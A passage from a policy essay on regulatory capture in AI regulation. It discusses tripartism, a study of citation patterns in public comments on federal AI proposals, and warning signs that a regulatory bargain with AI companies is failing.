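Public inspectors can also grow too close to the industry. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy they called tripartism. The law gives a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to sue over a breach if the regulator does not. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the officials.

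In AI regulation, the group could read the full text of an audit under the same confidentiality rules as the evaluators. Choosing the group is the hard part. Consumer groups may want better products sooner, while safety groups may want them later, and both can fairly claim to represent the public. Companies could also capture the group, perhaps by funding it. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted other groups to be able to compete for the role. An AI law could reopen the role to competition every few years and exclude any organisation that takes money from a covered developer, though that exclusion would rule out several of the best-informed ones.

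Thomas Metcalf argues in "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025) that remedies like these can't be relied on to prevent capture. One reason to agree is that one remedy can undermine another. A ban on hiring from the labs keeps out people who might favor their old employers. But few people understand frontier models without having worked at a lab, so the ban could leave the agency more dependent on what companies tell it.

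Companies' control over information may be the hardest problem. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments when they propose a rule, and some scholars fear that companies use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested one part of the problem using 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, after checking the model's accuracy on hand-labelled comments.

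Businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter.

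Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters they examined for self-citation, 38 produced 55 per cent of the self-citations, and ten of those 38 were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, compared with 39 per cent for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further research.

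They conclude that public comments alone give little support to the fear that companies capture regulators through information. But they counted the evidence that commenters supplied and did not measure its influence on officials. A company that can brief an agency's staff in person has less need to cite evidence in its written comments, and a trade association can supply the legal citations on its behalf. Congress could require the regulator to publish a log of its meetings with companies, along with any documents they hand over. Whenever the regulator changes a rule at a company's request, it should also have to identify the evidence for the change and who paid for that evidence.

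### Signs that a deal is failing

A deal can fail without anyone openly breaking it. Legislators can watch for these signs:

- The agency keeps missing deadlines for detailed rules, while the company already enjoys its side of the bargain.
- Audits find nothing serious, but victims, foreign testers or journalists keep discovering incidents.
- Evaluators get less access each time they renew their agreements, or their reports contain more redactions.
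- An evaluator that published a critical report loses its place, or employees stop talking to evaluators.
- The company asks for a temporary exemption and then asks to extend it.
- Officials who wrote the rules leave to work for the companies that follow them.
- Companies pay fines promptly and change nothing, which suggests that the fines cost less than obeying.

Some of these have innocent explanations. A fall in reported incidents, for instance, could mean that models have become safer or that companies have stopped reporting. Officials can find out which by testing a random sample of models themselves and comparing the results with the companies' reports. If the tests find 20 serious faults and the companies had reported only five of them, the reporting duty is not working, and the agency should suspend the benefits the companies received for accepting it.
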